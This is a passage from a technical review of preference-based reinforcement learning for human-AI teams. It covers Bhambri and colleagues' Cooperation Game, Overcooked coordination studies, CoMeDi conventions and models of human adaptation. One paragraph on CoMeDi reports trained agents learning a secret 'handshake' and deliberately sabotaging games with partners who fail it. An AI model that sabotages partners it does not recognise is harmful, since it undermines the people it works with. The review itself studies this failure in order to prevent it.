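The last two rows of the table show the clearest failure. In those rows, the comparator was a single model that saw the instructions for both team members, so its solutions could be better coordinated than anything two separate models could produce. Training still pushed the team towards those solutions, and programming results fell well below those of the untrained pair. The comparator was also larger than either team member, which could have made its solutions hard to match. But most of the damage seems to have come from the extra information.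 When Liu and colleagues used comparators twice the size of the team's models and gave them the same restricted view, the reward-model version still passed 48.8% of the programming tests, compared with 20.3% when the comparator saw everything.

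## What changes when the person who judges is also a member of the team?

When every member of a team is an artificial agent, the training program controls them all. Once it has a good reward, it can search for the best joint behaviour and give each agent its part. If one member is a person, the program can train only the others, and they have to adapt to the person's own policy.

Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a two-armed robot in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (later revised as *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*). A person controls the arm that holds a peg, and the agent controls the arm that holds a square plate with a hole in it. The person has already decided where to take the peg and how to insert it. They want the plate to be horizontal and in place on time,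 and the agent's arm to approach slowly, for safety. The agent starts without any of this information. Demonstrating the agent's job would be awkward because the person's arm holds the peg, not the plate. But the person can watch two clips of both arms and pick the better one.

### The Cooperation Game

Bhambri and colleagues turn this situation into what they call the Human-AI PbRL Cooperation Game, where PbRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. It is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older framework in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The game has these elements:

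| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Where both cooks are, what they carry and what is in the pot |
| $A^H$ and $A^R$ | The actions available to the human and to the robot | Moving, picking up an onion, serving a soup |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Two cooks who walk at each other stay where they are |
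| $R_\theta(s, a^H, a^R)$ | The reward that both players receive, where $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences | How much the person likes what the two cooks are doing |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a later soup counts |

Before play begins, the person works out one or more acceptable pairs of policies, each with one policy for themselves and one for the agent. To do this, they need some knowledge of what the agent can do. The person then follows their own policy while the agent learns from comparisons in the usual way.

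The players also choose their actions based only on the current state. This simplifies the mathematics, but it rules out a person who remembers that the agent blocked the hatch twice and starts going round the other way.

Akrour and colleagues were already ranking the behaviour of swarms in 2011, so Bhambri and colleagues go too far in describing their work as the first exploration of preference-based reinforcement learning beyond a single agent. The human teammate was not entirely new either, since *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* had described how a robot helper can learn which division of the work a human operator prefers. The Cooperation Game's contribution is to combine a human teammate with the modern loop of comparisons, reward model and policy learning.

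### What the reward covers

An observer's reward for a single agent depends on what that agent does, but in the Cooperation Game the reward depends on the actions of both players, including the person judging. Bhambri and colleagues include in this reward the person's goals for the team, for themselves and for the robot, along with any preferences about how the robot behaves. In the example of the two arms, the task is to get the peg into the hole. The person's part is the path of the peg, and the agent's part is the slow approach. Meeting in the right place at the right time depends on both.

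A team member's preference about which jobs they do themselves can change what the agent should do. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, imagine a person unloading a dishwasher with a robot they don't trust with glasses and china. The person would rather unload those themselves, so a robot that emptied the whole machine would finish the task but disappoint them. Zhao and colleagues therefore add three rewards: one for the task, one for the jobs the person prefers to do, and one for the jobs that suit the robot. The robot has to learn only the reward for the person's preferred jobs.

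Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide the reward differently. A robot passes pizza ingredients to a person, who assembles the pizza. The robot knows the reward for reaching the goal but not the person's preferences, which have the form

$$R^{pref}(s,a^R,a^H) = w^\top \phi_R(s,a^R) + w^\top \phi_H(s,a^H)$$

Here $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ describe the features of each player's action that might matter to the person, and the weights $w$ describe how much each feature matters. Both players have the same weights, so there is only one set to learn.

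The formula has no term for the combination of two simultaneous actions, so it cannot represent the soup table, where whether a cook's choice is good or bad depends entirely on the other cook's choice. This matters less when the players take turns. Once the person has put tomatoes in the pot, the state includes them, and a feature of the robot's action can record whether its ingredient matches. The general reward $R_\theta$ can represent any combination, but an agent that uses it has more to learn from the same number of comparisons.

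### Why a correct reward is not enough

Suppose the reward model has learned the soup table perfectly, with 10 for a match on tomato, 8 for a match on onion and 0 for a mismatch. These payoffs determine the 4/9 threshold for making tomato soup, but not the probability that the person makes tomato soup, which depends on the person.

An agent that assumes its partner chooses at random expects to earn 5 from tomato soup and 4 from onion soup, so it makes tomato soup. If the person always makes onion soup, the team earns 0 instead of the 8 it would have earned had the agent made onion soup too.

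The agent can't work out the person's choice from the reward, because both matching pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. The person may never have thought of the tomato plan, as Bhambri and colleagues expect some people to come up with only one strategy. A program that trained both cooks could switch them to the tomato plan together, but here one cook is a person, so the program can switch only the other.

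If the person makes tomato soup with probability $p$, the wrong choice costs the agent

$$|10p - 8(1-p)| = |18p - 8|$$

The loss is 8 with a person who always makes onion soup and 10 with one who always makes tomato, but close to zero if $p$ is near 4/9. Mistakes about the partner therefore do the most harm with the most predictable people. However, the agent does not need an exact estimate. If the person makes tomato soup 20% of the time, any estimate below 4/9 leads the agent to choose onion, which is worth 6.4 on average, compared with 2 for tomato.

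An agent that knows how its partner behaves can do well even with a faulty reward model. If the model reverses the two payoffs, assigning 10 to onion soup and 8 to tomato, but the agent knows that the person always makes onion soup, it will make onion soup too and earn the full true payoff of 8.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this problem is easy to miss in competitive games. In the paper's first example, an agent plans for the best move its opponent could make and expects 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the second example, the players share the payoff. The agent aims for an outcome worth 8, expecting its partner to do the same, but the partner makes the wrong move and they get 1, the worst possible result.

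The same weakness appeared in Overcooked, although the agents there trained on the true score. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. The program's poor play was only part of the reason, because an agent trained with it did far better. The pattern also appeared with real people, but less strongly. A bad model of a partner can also be worse than none, because some planning agents that relied on an inaccurate imitation got stuck.

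In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an example very close to the soup table. In one of their kitchens, the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is quicker. They trained an agent with a set of artificial partners who had all settled on onion soup. When its new partner fetched tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worthless. The training reward assigned the correct value to a mixed soup, but training had not prepared the agent for someone who wanted tomatoes. Comparisons might have helped, since in the Cooperation Game a liking for tomatoes would be part of the reward. They would help less with someone who likes both soups but always makes onion.

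How much the labels reveal about the person's policy depends on how the person judges. Bhambri and colleagues write that the person prefers the clip with the higher return, and that both players in that clip also act as the person planned. These two standards agree only if the plan is the best joint behaviour. Suppose someone who plans to make onion soup compares a clip of two cooks making onion soup with a clip of two cooks making tomato soup, which earns a higher return. If they judge by the plan, the reward model will rank the onion clip higher, and even an agent that treats its partner as random will choose onion. If they judge by the return, the labels do not show which soup they will make. In Bhambri's experiments, the programs that labelled the clips chose the one with the higher return.

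Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make a similar distinction for AI assistants. Training from annotators' ratings treats the human as an outside source of feedback, but an assistant that shares a task with its user also needs a model of how the user will respond to its actions. The three settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Who acts | What a label judges | What the program must model |
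|---|---|---|---|
| Observer of one agent | The agent | The agent's behaviour | The observer's reward |
| Observer of a team | Several agents, which the program can train together | Joint behaviour, or one agent's contribution to it | The reward for combinations of actions, and often each agent's share of the credit |
| Judge inside the team | The agent and the person | Joint behaviour, including the judge's own actions | The person's reward and the person's policy |

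Unlike a program that acts alone, a program with a human teammate needs data on what that person actually does, and it cannot produce this data by running the simulator for longer.

### Human flexibility

Bhambri and colleagues use two quantities to describe how hard the person's policy is to learn. The first is human flexibility, the number of different policies the person is willing to follow in the task.

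The paper's formal definition is inconsistent. A person is "$\epsilon$-H-flexible" if their number of policies equals $\epsilon - 1$, which would make someone with a single policy 2-flexible. Elsewhere, the paper describes that person as 1-flexible, and another passage links a single policy to $\epsilon = 0$, for which the formula gives $-1$ policies. Setting flexibility equal to the number of policies avoids the problem, so a person with one policy has a flexibility of 1 and a person with three has a flexibility of 3.

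The count covers only the person's own policies, so someone who always moves the peg along the same path has a flexibility of 1, even if they accept the plate anywhere in a large area and at any angle. The count also ignores how much the policies differ. Walking round the counter to the left or to the right counts as two policies, just as making onion or tomato soup does.

Whether flexibility helps depends on who chooses the policy. If the person will make either soup and lets the agent decide, they can both make tomato and earn 10. Bhambri and colleagues instead require the agent to work with every one of the person's policies. In each training episode, the simulated person follows a single policy drawn at random. If the agent must choose its soup before seeing what the person does, its best choice is tomato, which earns 5 on average if the two policies are equally likely. With a rigid partner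 who always makes onion soup, it could earn 8. In a longer task, the agent might see the person pick up an onion and change its plan in time.

Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that they could have asked the agent to work with only one or some of the policies. Their results on flexibility therefore apply to a person who varies their behaviour without consulting the agent, which is only one possible meaning of "flexible".

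### Access to the human policy

The second quantity is access to the human policy, the share of training episodes in which the agent sees the person's real actions. Bhambri and colleagues let the agent practise in a simulator that can fill in the person's actions, so the person doesn't have to play throughout training. With 50% access, the agent sees real actions for the first half of training and simulated ones after that. With no access, it sees only simulated actions.

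The imagined actions in their experiments are random, so the agent practises with the random partner from the soup example. Suppose the real person always makes onion soup and the agent gives equal weight to everything it has experienced. If the share of real episodes is $f$, the agent's partner has made tomato soup in $(1-f)/2$ of all episodes. This is below the 4/9 threshold only if $f$ is above 1/9, so an agent with 10% access would fall just short and make tomato soup. An agent that relied mainly on recent experience could do worse, because it might learn to make onion soup while the person was there and unlearn it afterwards.

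The person's absence also means that the clips they compare can show their own character doing things they would never do, and they still have to judge the team. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that a program could instead learn to imitate the person's real actions, but leave this to later work.

### Specified Orchestration

The game is easiest for the agent in the version that Bhambri and colleagues call Specified Orchestration. The person has one policy, and the agent has full access to it, meaning that it can see what the person does in each situation that comes up. The agent does not need a written description of the policy.

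This version reduces to the single-agent problem because the person's behaviour becomes part of the environment. If the person follows a fixed policy $\pi_H$, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

The program can average the reward over the person's actions in the same way. If the person always makes onion soup, the soup table shrinks to one column, in which tomato is worth 0 and onion is worth 8. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find the best response without any game theory. Carroll and colleagues did the same when they trained an agent with an imitation of human players and treated the imitation's moves as part of the kitchen's dynamics.

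Credit assignment becomes simpler too. If two clips start from the same state, any difference between them comes from the agent's choices or from chance. The person may act differently in the two clips, but only because they faced different situations.

The reduction does not work as neatly if the person's goal changes from one episode to the next and the agent can't see it. Finding a best response to a fixed human policy is still a single-agent problem, but part of the state is hidden, which can make it hard. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this case in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a simulated person knows which house to build and the assistant does not. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm contributed, on balance, nothing to the house. One using their own method, which plans ahead using predictions of the person's actions and the reward, built 27% of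 the house and cut the person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

Bhambri and colleagues treat performance under Specified Orchestration as a loose upper bound on what preference-based methods can achieve with a human teammate because, they reason, it removes every difficulty except asking for preferences, fitting the reward and learning the policy. The bound is loose because it assumes that the person settles on one plan, keeps to it and is there throughout training, so a realistic team may do much worse. An agent that has learned to work with one person may also fail with another. For example, an agent trained with the onion cook would earn 0 with a cook who always makes tomato soup.

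It is not a strict limit either. The score depends on the algorithm and on the person's plan. The best possible agent earns 8 with the onion cook, but it could earn 10 with a person willing to follow its lead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a more demanding standard. Both the human and the assistant learn, and their total reward is compared with a set fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. If that fraction is 1, a team with the onion cook falls at least 2 points short in every round, however well the agent learns.

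## How well do methods built for a single agent work with a human teammate?

Bhambri and colleagues tested their Cooperation Game with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods designed to save an observer's time. All three did well when the second player followed one policy and was present throughout training, and much worse otherwise. It is less clear what this means for a human teammate, because programs did both the acting and the judging that a person would do.

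### What changed in the algorithms

At each step, the agent chooses its own action and the program supplies one for the human. While the access budget lasts, the program takes the human's action from the policy drawn for that episode. After that, it picks the action at random. The program stores both actions with the rest of the step's data. Everything else, including the design of the neural networks, is the same as for one agent.

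It is unclear whether the learned reward model takes the human's action as input. In the Cooperation Game, the reward depends on both players' actions, but in the pseudocode the learned reward is a function of the state alone. The appendix adds an action to the input without specifying whose. If the human's action is not an input, its effect can only be inferred from the states that follow. This is probably good enough for a running robot, whose speed is part of the state, but it would fail in the soup game, where the payoff depends on what the partner chooses at that moment.

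### Overtaking and running

In the first of three highway tasks, the human drives in the left lane of a three-lane road, with the agent's car behind. The agent has to overtake and return to the left lane while avoiding other traffic. The human wants it to pass in the right lane, not the middle one. In the second task, both cars start in the right lane and the human wants the agent to pass in the far left lane. In the third, both cars start in the middle lane and the agent can overtake only on the left.

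Bhambri and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand. For the first task they are:

| Position of the agent's car | Reward |
|---|---|
| Left lane, behind the human | −0.5 |
| Left lane, ahead of the human | 1 |
| Middle lane, at least 10 units behind | −0.25 |
| Middle lane, at least 10 units ahead | 0.5 |
| Middle lane, closer than that | −1 |
| Right lane | 0.25 |

Suppose that in a 30-step clip the agent spends 10 steps behind the human, 5 squeezing past in the middle lane and 15 in front. If the reward applies at every step, the clip's total reward is 5. A clip in which the agent stays in the right lane and never finishes overtaking has a total of 7.5, so the simulated teacher prefers it. The labels therefore reflect a preference about how to overtake as well as the goal of getting ahead.

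The other five tasks use simulated bodies that have to learn to move forward. Bhambri and colleagues divided the joints of each body between the two players:

| Body | The human controls | The agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Right leg | Left leg |
| Hopper | Thigh | Lower leg and foot |
| Cheetah | Front joints | Back joints |
| Ant | Front left and back right legs | The other two legs |
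| Swimmer | First joint | Second joint |

These bodies are convenient because they are standard tests for single-agent methods, but controlling part of one is an odd task for a person. Training on Cheetah lasts a million steps, and the simulator normally runs at 20 steps per simulated second. At that speed, a person with full access would have to work the front joints for almost 14 hours. Answering the 1,400 comparisons would take only one or two hours at the pace of Christiano's contractors. Acting could therefore be most of a human teammate's work, and single-agent methods were not designed to reduce it.

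### The scripted human

To create a partner for the agent, Bhambri and colleagues first trained one central controller on the true reward to move the whole body or drive both cars. They then used the controller's actions for the human's part and had the agent learn the rest from comparisons.

This guarantees that a compatible partner exists, because the controller's discarded half is one. It also makes the agent's job easier in some ways than the original single-agent task, because the agent has fewer joints to control and an expert is already moving the others. On the highway, the controller was rewarded for getting the agent's car in front, so it may have learned to slow the human's car down to help.

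The scripted human responds only to the current state, so it never learns that this agent's half of the body tends to stumble. It may also react badly to each stumble, because it trained with a competent other half and had less practice recovering from the other half's mistakes.

A second program, an oracle like B-Pref's, compared pairs of clips and chose the one with the higher total true reward, or picked at random if the totals were equal. For the running tasks, the true reward was the simulator's built-in reward, so the "human" had no preferences beyond performing the task well.

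### Results

Each learning curve shows the mean and standard deviation of three runs. Bhambri and colleagues tested Specified Orchestration on all eight tasks, but they tested the harder conditions only on the highway and on Cheetah:

| Human's policies | Access to real actions | Result for all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| One | Full | High returns on all eight tasks |
| Three, with one drawn for each episode | Full | Lower returns, with a larger drop on Cheetah |
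| One | First 50% of training on the highway, first 10% on Cheetah | Returns fall sharply when the real actions stop |
| One | None | Much lower returns than with full access |

Bhambri and colleagues call the returns under Specified Orchestration optimal, but they also report that RUNE consistently beat SURF and PEBBLE on the running tasks, so at least those two methods must have had room to improve. The paper shows curves but no table of final returns, so the size of each loss is hard to state.

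RUNE's lead may not hold in other settings. SURF ran with a confidence threshold of 95%, which had done worse than 99% in SURF's original tests. On the highway, the methods also used clips of different lengths (30 steps for PEBBLE, 20 for RUNE and 15 for SURF), so a label did not provide the same information in each.

The adapted programs' good results under Specified Orchestration are not surprising, since that condition reduces to a single-agent problem. The programs learned from 1,400 comparisons, the same number that had been enough for PEBBLE to match the true reward in some single-agent running tasks. These results provide less evidence about how well the programs handle the difficulties of a team.

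### Why the returns fell

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that restricted access severely damages reward learning. They may well be right, because when the human's joints move at random, most clips show a body failing to run, and the comparisons contain little good teamwork for the reward model to learn from. Some of the differences between clips also come from random movement in the human's half of the body.

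But the timing of the drop in the partial-access tests suggests another explanation. Returns fell as soon as the real actions stopped, before the agent had much time to learn anything wrong. If the curves score the agent with whichever partner it has at that point in training, a drop is inevitable. An agent that has learned to make onion soup with the onion cook earns 8. If a cook who chooses at random takes over, the same agent earns 4 on average, although its policy and reward model are as good as before.

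Two measurements would separate these explanations. If the agent's return recovers when the partner's real policy is restored after training, most of the fall came from the substitute partner. If the reward model has become worse at picking the better of two new clips with the real partner, the missing actions have damaged reward learning too.

Random actions are also a weak stand-in for an absent person. Even a crude imitation of the person's earlier actions would keep the Cheetah's front joints moving in roughly the right rhythm. The tests therefore show what happens when a program doesn't try to model the person. All of the human's time was also used at the start of training. A person with an hour to give might help more by joining one episode in ten throughout training, so that the agent keeps encountering the person's real policy as it improves. No task was tested at more than one partial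 level of human access, either 50% or 10%, so the results cannot show how much human time would be enough.

The drop with three alternating policies may have a simpler cause. The agent chooses its action from the current state and has no record of what the human did earlier. If the state does not reveal which policy the human is following, the agent has to compromise even with a perfect reward, as in the soup game.

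An agent with a memory can do better. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. Several existing methods that build up information about the partner during play succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who did not adapt. The figure is not directly comparable, because these agents trained on the true reward and had a different task. Still, it suggests that having several possible partners need not be a serious obstacle if the agent can work out which one it has, which makes explanations based on reward learning alone less convincing.

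### What the labels leave out

People don't always prefer the clip with the higher task reward, so labels computed from that reward can differ from the ones people would give. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study of single-robot tasks in which five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In one kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that earns a high reward can still look clumsy or indirect. A teammate might object to such behaviour even more, because they would have to work around it.

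The task score can also hide poor teamwork. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one cook in Overcooked did something the other then used, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to put in the pot. They paired 31 people with four kinds of agent, all trained mainly on the task score. The correlation between the score and the number of these exchanges was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, but only 0.19 in one where either cook could do the whole job. The agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate in the second kitchen, compared with 37% to 41% in the first.

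The split bodies are more like the first kitchen, so their task reward probably measures fairly well whether the two halves work together. This is less clear for the highway, where an agent can overtake a driver who helps only by staying in lane. In either case, a teacher that judges only by the task reward gives no credit for accepting help unless the score improves. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful exchanges to the training reward in preliminary experiments, the agents cooperated more and their scores changed little. A person could in principle encourage the same exchanges by comparing clips, without writing a formula, but no one in that study gave preferences to train an agent.

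Real partners would bring other difficulties. Bhambri and colleagues warn that the agent's erratic behaviour during training may frustrate or tire the person, and that someone who does not trust the agent to learn may give less useful feedback. Their simulated teacher's answers do not get worse as training goes on or when the agent behaves badly.

### The study with 20 people

The paper's September 2024 revision adds a study in which 20 people played a game with an agent. It compared a flexible condition with a rigid one based on Specified Orchestration to test whether human flexibility matters and whether a fixed plan is useful. The study did not use the participants' preferences to train the agent, so it cannot show whether preference learning works with human teammates.

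The paper's table of results gives these times:

| | Flexible | Rigid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 112 seconds | 81 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Active time | 82 seconds | 52 seconds | 30 seconds |

The time outside active play was almost the same, at 30 and 29 seconds, so nearly all of the saving came from active play. However, the paper's text gives the pairs of times as 93 and 46 seconds, and 121 and 76 seconds. The two sets of figures cannot both be right for the same measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

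The rigid condition also highlighted the player's next move, which saves time on deciding even if having a single plan doesn't help. The highlighting could also reduce the workload that participants reported. To separate the effects of the plan and the highlighting, an experiment would need four conditions: a fixed or a free plan, each with and without highlighting. If people with a fixed plan were still faster without highlighting, the plan itself would explain the difference.

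Practice may also have affected the results. Bhambri and colleagues do not report varying the order of the conditions, so if participants played the rigid version second, they may have been faster partly because they already knew the game.

The paper also leaves four of its 20 participants unaccounted for, since it reports only groups of 6 and 10. The larger group is half of all participants, but it would be 70% if the missing four belonged to it, which is enough to change the impression of how common a response was.

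Even a clean result from the study would support a narrower conclusion than the simulations do. The simulations test whether an agent can learn its part when the human's policy is fixed, while the study measures whether people finish sooner when their own part is fixed. A plan could make the agent's task easier and still annoy the person who has to follow it, or save the person effort but leave the agent with a reward that is hard to learn.

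### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, or a version in which a real teammate's comparisons train the agent while the two do the task together. The same laboratory has continued to study human-AI teams, but with agents that learn from a known reward. Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL with 25 people, who completed 79.6% of deliveries with it and 52.0% with the strongest earlier method. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with real people it has never met. But the goal was always to deliver a salad, so the agent didn't need to learn what its partner wanted from the team.

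The closest experiment with real preferences, by another group, is *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024). Participants interacted with a physical robot arm that already had a trained policy. Over ten trials, each person experienced pairs of the arm's movements and chose between them. They then judged another 190 pairs on video, and the researchers fitted a separate reward model to each person's 200 answers. Starting from a trained policy is sensible because it spares people the erratic movements of early training, and 200 answers is a manageable number. But 95% of the answers came from watching video, so the reward models were still trained mostly on observers' preferences.

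## What happens when the person adapts to the agent?

The scripted partners in Bhambri's experiments never changed how they played, but people do. Someone who has shared a kitchen with an agent for a week will have learned which way it turns and which jobs it neglects, and will act differently as a result, even if they still prefer the same soup. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as at least two parties changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time while working together.

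Few studies let the person and the agent adapt to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only the AI adapted in eight, only the person adapted in 12, and neither adapted in the other 23.

### Old data about a new partner

An agent can treat a partner with a fixed policy as part of the kitchen. If the partner's policy changes, the kitchen in effect has new rules, and recordings made before the change still describe the old rules.

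Suppose the person made tomato soup 20% of the time last week and makes it 60% of the time this week. The agent has recorded 100 rounds from last week and 50 from this week. From all 150 rounds, it estimates a 33% chance of tomato, which is below the 4/9 threshold, so it makes onion soup. It earns 3.2 a round on average, when tomato would earn 6. The agent may have caused the change itself. If the person switched to tomato because the agent kept making it, and the agent switched to onion because the person used to make onion, their soups still don't match.

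The person's earlier answers to comparisons remain usable after they adapt. Their preferences haven't changed, so they would judge a clip of two cooks making tomato soup the same way they did last week, and a reward model that takes both players' actions into account can keep using the old labels. The stored experience that PEBBLE reuses is more of a problem, because each stored step also records what happened next, which depended on how the partner behaved at the time. Recalculating the rewards can't correct that.

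One remedy is for the agent to use only its most recent episodes with a partner. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that reads recordings of these episodes and predicts the best response, without retraining. Performance improved with up to five recorded episodes, then fell as more were added. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to early episodes that no longer represent how the partner behaves. When they suddenly replaced one artificial partner with another, the agent took one to six episodes to recover. They also tested it with 36 people, who each played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. It scored 63.5 on average, compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner.

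*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a gentler kind of forgetting. The agent sorts possible partners into types and gives each type a weight, which grows when that type predicts the partner's next move well. After each update, the agent redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the types. Suppose there are two types, an onion cook and a tomato cook, and each round multiplies the odds in favour of the correct type by four. If the partner cooks onions for 20 rounds and then switches to tomatoes, an agent that doesn't redistribute weight needs 20 more rounds to return to even odds. An agent that redistributes 5% each round favours the tomato cook after three.

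In a simulated test where the partner changed halfway through, the version without this sharing did not detect the change and earned less in the second half. The full method also scored higher than two other agents in a study with 119 people. But each person played only one four-minute round with each agent, so they had little time to adapt.

### Conventions

After some time together, a pair often settles into a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of coordinating. For example, driving on the right works because everyone does it, and driving on the left would work equally well. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) represents a convention as a joint policy, and calls it an equilibrium convention if it is also a Nash equilibrium. Both matching pairs in the soup table qualify, although they are not entirely arbitrary, since one has a higher payoff.

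Most conventions concern smaller details than which soup to make. Two agents that learn together may come to rely on onions always arriving from the right, and one of them may fail when a person brings the onions from the left. In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in their salad kitchen. Agents always succeeded with their training partners, but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other pairs. They often failed even when both had settled on the same salad.

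Sarkar and colleagues wanted an agent that could fit in with whatever convention a person brought. Their method, CoMeDi, builds up a set of conventions one at a time and then trains a single agent on all of them. Each new convention $\pi_n$ should make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - w_X\, J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + w_M\, J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the expected return when both players follow the new convention. The second is the return when one of them follows $\pi^*$, the most compatible convention already in the set. In the soup game, suppose the set contains tomato and $w_X$ is 1. Leaving the third term aside, another tomato convention scores 10 − 10 = 0, while onion scores 8 − 0 = 8, so the program adds onion. Players who take different routes around the same counter still work well together, so the two routes would not count as different conventions.

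The third term prevents players from making two nearly identical conventions look incompatible. With only the first two terms, they can do this by learning a handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start. They cooperate if the partner responds as expected and sabotage the game if not. In a small balancing game, players trained this way stepped off the beam, incurring a large penalty, in 16% of games with a partner from the other convention. CoMeDi therefore adds practice games that start with a random mixture of familiar and unfamiliar play and then switch without warning to the new convention. $J_M$ is the return from the second part. A player who sabotages the start now lowers its own later score, and players trained with this term stopped stepping off the beam.

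Twenty-five people then played Overcooked with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily block each other. The CoMeDi agent scored 3.68 on average. The version without the third term scored 2.48. An agent trained on statistically varied partners scored 2.24, and one trained only with itself scored 2.08. People paired with an expert human scored 3.25.

CoMeDi probably won largely because it coped when people departed from their usual convention. Discovering how people play can be only part of the explanation. Sarkar and colleagues looked at the moments that clearly belonged to one of their eight conventions, and half belonged to the first, which was the same as the policy of the agent trained only with itself. That convention was also the most common one for 20 of the 25 people, yet the agent trained only with itself came last. No one kept to a single convention throughout.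 The CoMeDi agent copes with these changes without using the history of play. It adapts to what the person is doing now and doesn't predict how they will change.

### A model of how people adapt

To make such a prediction, an agent needs a model of how the person adapts. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) proposed one for a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensors a better view, or faces away from it. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

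Each way of doing the task is a mode. After a disagreement, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability $\alpha$, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0 never switches, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 switches immediately. The person remembers only the last few steps and responds to what the robot did most often in them.

The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ at first, so it treats five values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 0.5. The first disagreement doesn't change this estimate, because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot will do. If the person then keeps to their own mode, the estimate falls to 0.25, and after a second refusal it falls to 0.17. If they switch at the first chance, it rises to 0.75. These figures leave out a small allowance for random actions. The robot plans with this estimate,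 weighing what it might learn from another disagreement against the delay.

The length of the memory mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled each person as remembering only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When the person returned to their original choice, the robot mistook this for adaptation. The main experiments used a memory of three steps.

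A switching probability doesn't explain why people switch. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gradually learns what the robot can do. *Modeling Human Adaptation in Repeated Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis and Srinivasa, 2017) describes this person as making the best response to the robot according to their own, possibly distorted, idea of the reward. Someone who believes that the agent always burns tomato soup will keep making onion soup until they see the agent make a good tomato soup. The agent may therefore benefit from showing what it can do, even if that lowers the immediate reward. In an experiment with people, teams did better when the robot used this model than when it assumed people would adapt completely.

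### Insist or comply?

The soup table shows what is at stake. The person starts with onion. The agent can comply and earn 8 every round, or insist on tomato, earning nothing until the person switches and 10 a round from then on. If the person switches with probability $\alpha$ after each failed round, insisting for $n$ rounds earns on average

$$10n - 10\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

The fraction is the expected number of failed rounds. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the totals are:

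| Rounds | Insist on tomato | Comply with onion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.6 | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 180 | 160 |

Insisting becomes worthwhile after about $5/\alpha$ rounds, which is 10 rounds here but 50 for someone who switches only one time in ten. If the person never switches, insisting gains nothing.

An agent that doesn't know $\alpha$ can insist briefly to see whether the person switches. Suppose half of all people switch after one failure and the other half never do. The agent makes tomato for two rounds, and changes to onion if the person hasn't switched by the second. Over 20 rounds it earns 190 with the first kind of person and 144 with the second, an average of 167. Complying from the start earns 160, and insisting to the end averages 95. Over 10 rounds, complying is better than testing, because it earns 80 and testing averages 77.

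Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a robot that plans this way with 69 people, who did the table task online by clicking buttons and watching videos. Everyone included had at first preferred the worse direction. The adaptive robot started with the better direction and switched to the person's direction if the person seemed unlikely to change. 57% of people ended up using the better direction with this robot, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never switched, so everybody had to follow it, and people trusted it less than they trusted the adaptive one.

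The calculation treats $\alpha$ as a fixed trait, but two further experiments suggest that it isn't entirely fixed. In the first experiment, 43 people did the task in two parts. Everyone who adapted to the robot in part one kept using its direction in part two, but only 13% of those who held out in part one switched in part two. The holdouts trusted the robot more after it gave way, and Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected this trust to make them more flexible, but the holdouts had also become more confident in their own way of doing the task.

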